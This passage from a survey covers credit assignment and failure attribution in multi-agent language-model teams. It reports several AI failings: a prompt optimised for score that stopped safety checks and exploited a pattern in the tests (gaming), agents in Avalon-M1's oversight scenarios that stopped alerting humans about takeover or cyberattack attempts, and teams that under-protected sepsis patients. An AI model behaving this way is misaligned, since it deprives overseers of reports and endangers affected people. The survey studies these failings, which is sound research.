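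A contribution signal subtracts a baseline that ignores the agent's own output, such as an estimate of what the others would have earned. Subtracting such a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, so the signal can help only by reducing noise, and an estimated contribution may add noise. The team gets a grade only for the answer the router picked, so one of Ben-Gal and Tong's estimators divides by the probability of being picked to make up for the missing grades. Once the router had become confident, some of those probabilities were tiny, and the estimator's mean squared update was 15.4 times that of the shared reward. The ratio averaged 0.37 with exact contributions and was 0.73 with a version of the estimator that omits the division.

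In small teams, the less noisy signals did not improve training. With three agents solving school maths problems, the shared reward raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, and two contribution signals raised it by 3.3 and 3.4, with no reliable difference between them. With nine agents, Ben-Gal and Tong trained identical copies of an agent on different signals within the same team. The copy trained on a contribution signal beat the copy trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At one of the higher learning rates, 4 of 10 shared-reward copies collapsed, while none of the 10 contribution-signal copies did.

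This is consistent with the noise in a shared reward growing with the number of teammates. It isn't conclusive evidence against winner-take-all, because the nine-agent router picked at random, which removes the bias. The contribution signal's lead over winner-take-all (21 of 30) was also not statistically significant. The evidence that the bias harms training comes from eight small simulated systems, and winner-take-all finished below the shared reward in all of them.

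### Re-running a message instead of predicting its value

Unlike a StarCraft battle, a team that works through text can often restart from an earlier point, so its trainer does not have to rely on a critic's predictions. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, use the trace, the full record of a team's messages, tool calls and decisions in one run. Their method, C3, credits a message in four steps:

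1. Restore the trace to the point just before the agent wrote the message.
2. Replace the message with an alternative drawn from the same agent's policy.
3. Let the later agents finish the run, several times if the budget allows, and record the rewards.
4. Compare the average reward after each alternative with the average after the others.

Suppose a planner writes four plans and a solver makes four attempts from each, with 3, 2, 2 and 1 successes. The first plan averages 0.75 and the other three average 0.42, so its advantage is +0.33. The last plan has an advantage of −0.33, and the middle two have 0. The calculation uses no learned predictions, so the only error is sampling noise.

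Chen and colleagues tested how well C3 assigns credit in a two-agent maths team made up of a planner and a solver. As a reference, they ran 16 fresh continuations from every alternative message. With four continuations, C3's ranking of the alternatives had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference. A critic trained on the same kind of runs reached 0.29, and it still fell short of C3 with four times as much data. Two independent references had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the highest score the test allowed. The critic was a small text model, and a larger one might do better.

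The training results are less clear-cut. With a limit of 512 tokens per message, the team trained with C3 scored 82.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition math problems, against 74.5% for a method that gives every message in a run the same credit and 69.3% for MAPPO. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, C3 reached 89.5%, but the untrained model already scored 88.5%. Much of the gain at 512 tokens may therefore come from learning to fit the work into a short message. C3 also used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO at the 2,048-token limit, because it regenerates only what comes after the message being evaluated.

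A shortcut that takes less compute is to delete an agent's message and measure how much the reward drops. Chen and colleagues show that this measures the value of the agent's presence rather than the quality of the particular message. The later agents read a prompt with a gap in it, and their reaction to the gap shifts the credit of every alternative message at that point by the same amount, no matter how many runs are used.

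The shift is the same for all the alternatives at a given point in the run, so it changes neither their order nor the average training update. It does matter when comparing credit between agents, because it differs from one point to another.

C3's guarantee holds only if the trace contains everything that affects the rest of the run, including tool results, the contents of any memory, and decisions about which agent acts next. The system may instead redraw random components, which adds noise but no bias. If an agent has changed a live website or sent an email, restoring the text does not undo that action, so the guarantee can fail. Chen and colleagues recommend assuming hidden state unless someone can show that the record is complete.

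### Checking the credit signal

Sampled credit can be little more than noise even when the method is unbiased. Chen and colleagues measure the noise by splitting each alternative's continuations into two halves, ranking the alternatives separately in each half, and correlating the two rankings. With four alternatives and four continuations each, this split-half reliability was 0.64 for the first message in the two-agent chain, 0.15 in a five-agent chain and 0.01 in a ten-agent chain.

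Reliability fell mostly because the alternatives' true values differed much less in the longest chain than in the shortest. The noise on each estimate also roughly doubled, but that is too little to explain the fall. If S is the variance of the true values and N is the variance of the noise in a four-run average, the expected reliability is S/(S + 2N). S falls from 0.077 to 0.003 and N rises from 0.023 to 0.049, so the expected reliability drops from 0.63 to 0.03. The first agent in the long chain only restates the problem, and nine others work on it afterwards, so it hardly matters which restatement they read. By the same formula, matching the two-agent figure would take roughly a hundred continuations per half instead of two, and the result would be a precise ranking of messages that make almost no difference. The measurements cover only the opening step, and it may be much easier to assign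 credit to later steps in the same chain.

Repeatable credit can also be wrong. A critic gives the same answer every time, so the split-half test cannot detect its errors, and its credit must be compared with fresh runs. Another check is to plant a known fault, as Ma and colleagues did by adding harmful skills to their agents' instructions and testing whether each method identified them as harmful. An earlier method, which credits the skills present in each run separately, misjudged two of the planted skills because a harmful skill present in successful runs gets some of the credit for their success. The new method, which compares several runs of the same question, identified every planted skill as harmful, and the agents recovered the score they had with clean instructions.

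None of these checks measures whether the agents are working together. Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, trained small language models on a shared reward in three grid-world games and then examined what each agent did. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, the team earned a high reward while one agent did all the work and its partner idled. This is the lazy-agent problem in a team whose members had separate trainable weights. The same training produced real cooperation in a second kitchen, because its layout meant the team could not deliver a meal unless the agents handed items to each other.

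Deleting an agent is a useful way to test whether its presence adds value. If the reward stays the same without it, the agent contributed nothing that the team needed. It may still have been a capable backup, like the second of two reviewers who both catch a bug, so someone also has to read the trace. Training can also produce improvements that barely change the reward. In Commons Harvest, where agents pick apples from patches that die if overharvested, Mao and Perrault found that training made the patches survive much better while the reward curve stayed nearly flat.

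## Safety risks of wrong credit, and how failures are traced

### Incentives to shirk

Economists also encountered the problem of shared outcomes in human teams. In 1982, Bengt Holmström proved that if team members divide exactly what the team produces, and only the total is visible, no way of dividing it makes full effort the best choice for everyone.

Suppose two workers can each make an effort that costs them 6 and adds 10 to the team's output. If both work and split the 20 equally, each ends up with 10 − 6 = 4. A worker who stops while the other carries on loses 5 in pay but saves 6 in effort, ending up with 5 instead of 4. Both therefore stop, and both get nothing. An unequal split doesn't help. Output falls from 20 to 10 whichever worker stops, so to keep both working, each worker's pay would have to fall by at least 6 when that happens. Their combined pay would then have to fall by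 at least 12, which is impossible because they share the whole output and it falls by only 10.

Paying each worker the full 10 that their effort adds removes the motive to stop. An employer who sees only the total can do this by giving each worker the whole output and charging each a fixed fee of 10. When both work, each takes home 10. If one stops, neither takes home anything and the employer keeps the remaining 10, so the scheme needs someone outside the team to take that money.

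In training, a reward is only a number, so the trainer can apply Holmström's remedy at no expense by giving every agent the full team score. The incentive to shirk returns when the trainer splits the score and also penalizes each agent individually, for example for every token it writes. If a safety check raises the team's score by 0.10 and adds 0.06 in token penalties for the agent that runs it, an agent rewarded with the full score gains 0.04 by checking. An agent rewarded with half the score loses 0.01, and training teaches it to skip the check. Without individual penalties, a fixed equal split would only make every update smaller.

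Token penalties can also do harm when the reward isn't split, if they exceed the real cost of the tokens or if the score leaves out the harm that a check prevents. The lazy agent problem has a different cause, since it can appear even when agents receive the full shared reward and have no private costs.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested whether language models respond to this incentive. Each agent in the game chooses among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe, and only another agent can find out which. That other agent can either earn 0.35 by doing its own work, or forgo those earnings and pay a fee to look up the hazard and post a warning. In the most controlled version, the partner follows a script and the prompt states the model's share of the team's prize. With a fee of 0.10, the model earns more by looking up the hazard only if its share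 exceeds 45%.

Across nine fees, three of the five models in this test switched between looking up the hazard and not doing so close to the calculated break-even point. GPT-5.6 Sol never looked it up when doing so was slightly unprofitable and always did when it was slightly profitable. Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra also switched near that point, but Opus still helped in 46% of all the cases where helping cost it money. Fable 5 helped in 98% of such cases. It understood the payoffs perfectly, and it sometimes said the other agent's safety mattered more than its own loss. In the version without a scripted partner, however, Fable looked up the hazard in only 6% of episodes at a fee of 0.15. The models were not trained on these payoffs, so the results show how they respond to incentives described in a prompt, not whether training on split rewards would produce the same behavior.

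In another of Malenfant's experiments, which is closer to training, an automatic method rewrote each model's instructions to raise the game's overall score. For Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of decisions to look up the hazard fell from 51% to 0.3%. The score had therefore rewarded a team that had almost stopped making its safety check. The new instructions relied on a pattern in the test cases, where the unsafe option always had the highest advertised value. Success fell to 12.5% with the pattern removed and to zero with it reversed.

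To correct this, Malenfant replays matched cases with and without the lookup and credits the lookup with the difference it makes. The matched cases look identical but hide different hazards, so guessing from appearances gains nothing. Instructions selected this way kept the agents looking up hazards under all three patterns, although the smaller open models often failed to use the warnings they received.

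### A team of nine trained on one reward

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), at the company General Reasoning, ran the largest test of a shared reward in this literature. In *Avalon-M1*, they trained a 120-billion-parameter model to play every role in a small organization. The orchestrator, a "CEO" agent, hires up to eight specialists, who work in shared files and talk on a message board. As in Jha and colleagues' smaller teams, every token gets the whole team's advantage over other runs of the same task. Unlike Kimi K2.5's training, the method freezes none of the agents.

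Training covered 147 environments, with a time limit that rose from two hours to just over five. The time limit gave the agents a reason to work in parallel, and a penalty discouraged the CEO from hiring fewer specialists than allowed. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The trained model did better with eight specialists than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and its average across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points higher. The gain was largest on a set of olympiad proofs, where the score rose from 23.8% to 39.0%. On two of the three software benchmarks, the team did worse than the single agent.

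Much of the advantage came from the extra text a team produces. A single agent with the same number of output tokens recovered about four-fifths of the gain, but took roughly three times as long. Still, two other models mostly scored lower as teams in the same software, so training probably helped Avalon-M1 work in a team. The share of teams in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67% during training. These results show that a team of nine can learn useful cooperation without per-agent credit. Zarov and colleagues did not train a version with per-agent credit, so nobody knows how much it would have added.

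They also tested the model in three simulated oversight scenarios, with 30 runs at each of ten points in training. In the first, agents could take control away from a human committee. In the second, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack that would earn credit for an impossible task. In the third, engineers had to decide whether to sign a doctored safety report. In all three, they could also alert a human authority.

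| Scenario | Harmful act | Reporting at step 50 | Reporting later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | No agent did it | 100% of runs | At most 7% from step 100 |
| Cyberattack | No agent joined | 77% of runs | 0–3% from step 150, 0% from step 186 |
| Doctored report | At least 99% of engineers refused | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at steps 165–170, 68% at step 190, 53% at step 200 |

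The agents continued to refuse throughout, but reporting collapsed in two scenarios and fell before recovering in the third. A test that measured only refusal would have missed this change. For most of training, the agents still recognized that they could raise the alarm. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the humans in 97% or more of runs up to step 180, and in 70% at step 200.

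Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting fell because training never rewarded it, but their experiments do not isolate the cause. They did not train a single agent on the same tasks for comparison, and they cite earlier work in which single agents also reported less when tasks became more complex. If their explanation is right, more precise credit would not solve the problem, because a report to an outsider that adds nothing to the team's score earns a difference reward of zero, or less if it uses up time. The score would have to reward reporting, and also penalize false alarms so that the agents don't learn to report everything.

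The shared reward did not make the agents more trusting in other games either. In a stag hunt, eight agents each choose between a safe payoff and a larger one that they receive only if at least six choose it. The share choosing the larger payoff fell from 98% to 56% over training. In their reasoning, the agents increasingly stressed the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but they did not use more openly selfish language.

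### Diffusion of responsibility

Teams can neglect safety even without any joint training. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to a single Claude agent and to a team of nine, with a project manager and eight coders running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both.

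The team's program caught fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, and about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 1 to 5 points for the two weaker models. Each coder on a team had a module to write, and no one was responsible for the safety of the whole program. Team members were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem if they did notice. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

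Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the authority to change anyone's code, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points on average. Adding a written safety specification from the project manager brought the gain to 32 points, and this combination was the only remedy that worked reliably on every model. Neither telling every coder to take personal responsibility nor having the agents review each other's work closed the gap.

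The evidence is weaker for a second task, a news recommender that had to balance getting views against limiting misinformation. On this task, Mythos Preview's team was only 3 points worse than the single agent, and the other four models' teams were 12 to 17 points worse. The combination again worked best, although it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6. Testing, noticing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

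### Finding the decisive error

When a team has already failed, a developer needs to know which agent to fix. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Everything before the mistake stays as it was, a correct action replaces it, and the later steps adjust to follow on correctly. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. Their Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, which three experts spent about 84 hours labeling. They compared three ways of having a language model find the error:

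- **All-at-once:** the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step-by-step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left.

With GPT-4o, all-at-once was the best at identifying the agent at fault, with 53.5% accuracy, because it assessed all the agents' work together. Step-by-step was the best at identifying the step at fault, but with only 14.2% accuracy. On logs of more than about 90 steps, all three procedures almost never found the right step. They were more useful when their results were combined across many failures of one system. All three then correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, which is enough for a developer to know where to start.

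Those logs recorded each agent's output but not its instructions or incoming messages. Without these, an investigator often can't tell whether an agent made a mistake or worked correctly from bad information. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 21% of the Who&When failures can't be attributed reliably for this reason. The paper's benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with full traces, including every agent's inputs, tool results and configuration. It also lets an investigator re-run the system from a suspect step, as C3 does when it assigns credit in training.

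*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to improve the analysis of the original Who&When logs. A language model lists suspicious steps and maps which steps depended on which. Without re-running anything, it then estimates how much the final answer would have improved if each step along a chain of dependence had been right.

| Failures | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best of three procedures, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
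| TraceElephant, outputs only | Investigating agent | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, full traces | Investigating agent | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, full traces | Investigating agent with re-runs | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When, short logs (about 9 steps) | DCFA | not given | 44.8% |
| Who&When, long logs (about 52 steps) | DCFA | not given | 20.7% |

In the three TraceElephant rows, adding the inputs and configuration to the record nearly doubled step accuracy, while re-running added only three more points. DCFA's gain came from its method, since the best earlier method, tested with the same six models, found the right step in 32.3% of the short logs and 16.7% of the long ones.

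All the 2026 figures assume that the investigator knows the correct answer to the task, but when a system fails in real use, the investigator often doesn't. Without the correct answer, accuracy on full traces fell from 65.9% to 59.1% for identifying the agent responsible and from 30.3% to 26.1% for identifying the step. The models in both 2026 studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

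### Failures with more than one cause

Better models won't help when there is no single right answer. Suppose both code reviewers from the earlier example miss the bug. If one catch was enough, correcting either reviewer would have prevented the failure, so both misses are decisive. Under the earliest-mistake rule, the blame then goes to whoever reviewed first. If both reviewers had to catch the bug, correcting only one would have changed nothing, so neither miss is decisive by itself. The Who&When definition avoids this second case by assuming that later agents act correctly after the fix, so the second reviewer in effect gets no blame.

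TraceElephant instead places the error at the point where failure became inevitable, taking into account what each agent was supposed to do. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to catch it, the verifier is blamed, because the team could still have recovered until then. Under the Who&When rule, the agent that invented the fact would be blamed. Accuracy on either benchmark therefore measures agreement with a particular rule for assigning blame, and even people applying the same rule don't always agree. TraceElephant's experts initially had agreement scores of 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

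When no single correction would have prevented a failure, Wang and colleagues choose the step whose correction would have helped most. In one of their cases, a team had to find the missing character in a short computer program. At step 8, the web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language. The orchestrator passed them on without checking at step 9, and an assistant made up a solution from them at step 12. Correcting step 8 or step 9 would have reduced the damage but not fully resolved the failure. DCFA picked step 12 because correcting it would have helped most. A developer can start there, but the choice leaves out the other two agents that contributed to the wrong answer.

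### Causal contribution and legal responsibility

All the methods above estimate causal contribution, or how the outcome would have changed if an agent had acted differently. Legal responsibility also depends on who owed a duty to the injured person, who controlled the system and what they could have foreseen. An agent can make the decisive error by following a bad instruction. A company can be at fault for releasing a team of agents without adequate checks, even if another company's agent made the error. Wang and colleagues warn that DCFA is a diagnostic aid and should not be used to judge accountability automatically.

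Hammond and colleagues use the term "accountability diffusion" for the difficulty of holding anyone responsible when many agents contribute to a harm. Anita Srinivasan, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, describes a case that could reach court, in which one company's agent hands a task to a second company's agent, which calls on a third company's, and the combination causes harm that no agent would have caused alone. A California law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not specify how to divide responsibility among the three companies.

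Srinivasan argues that existing legal doctrines fit such cases badly. The rules for defective components assume that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance, but an orchestrator may choose its agents during the task. Employer liability requires someone who authorized the action, and perhaps no person approved that combination of agents. Courts can divide fault among wrongdoers, but they need evidence of what each contributed. Srinivasan therefore proposes that the law require a record of every handoff, showing which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Legislators would still have to decide how to divide liability. They could, for example, presume that the orchestrator's developer is mainly responsible unless the developer shows otherwise.

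In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) also recommend detailed logs, with a separate identity for every running copy of an agent. Even after finding the agent at fault, an organization may be unable to trace it to anyone accountable if it was using an account shared by several people. Reid and colleagues add that some failures have no single point of fault because they arise from the interaction between agents.

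For this reason, Reid and colleagues advise organizations to assign accountability in advance to roles such as the system's owner or the person who approves its actions. Someone then has to answer for a failure even if nobody can identify the decisive error. Engineers still need the trace to repair the system, but accountability doesn't depend on a method that misidentifies the responsible agent in one failure out of three, even with full traces and re-runs.
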